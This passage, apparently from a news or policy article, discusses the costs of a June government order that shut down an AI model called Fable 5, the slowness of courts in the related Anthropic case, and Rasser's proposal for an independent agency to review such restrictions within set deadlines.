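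Cutting off the public also hurts the government. European officials and other allies complained in June about depending on decisions made in Washington, and Rasser warns that sudden shutdowns push customers toward Chinese models. A ban on one model does little if rivals sell something comparable, so officials would have to send letters to several developers. They could not recall open-weight models. These problems kept the June shutdown short, but a government at war might accept them for much longer.

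Courts might act too late. Judge Rita Lin took 27 days to block the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, which was quick for a case of that size, but the June order lasted only 18 days. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so the executive branch could prolong the order without anyone else's agreement.

Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency that would review such claims within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary restriction. The restriction would lapse unless the government justified it in writing within 30 days, after independent validation. A shutdown could have lasted longer on that timetable than June's did. But officials would have had to show their evidence to someone outside the dispute, and they could have chosen a milder remedy, such as requiring Anthropic to patch the classifier while Fable 5 stayed online.
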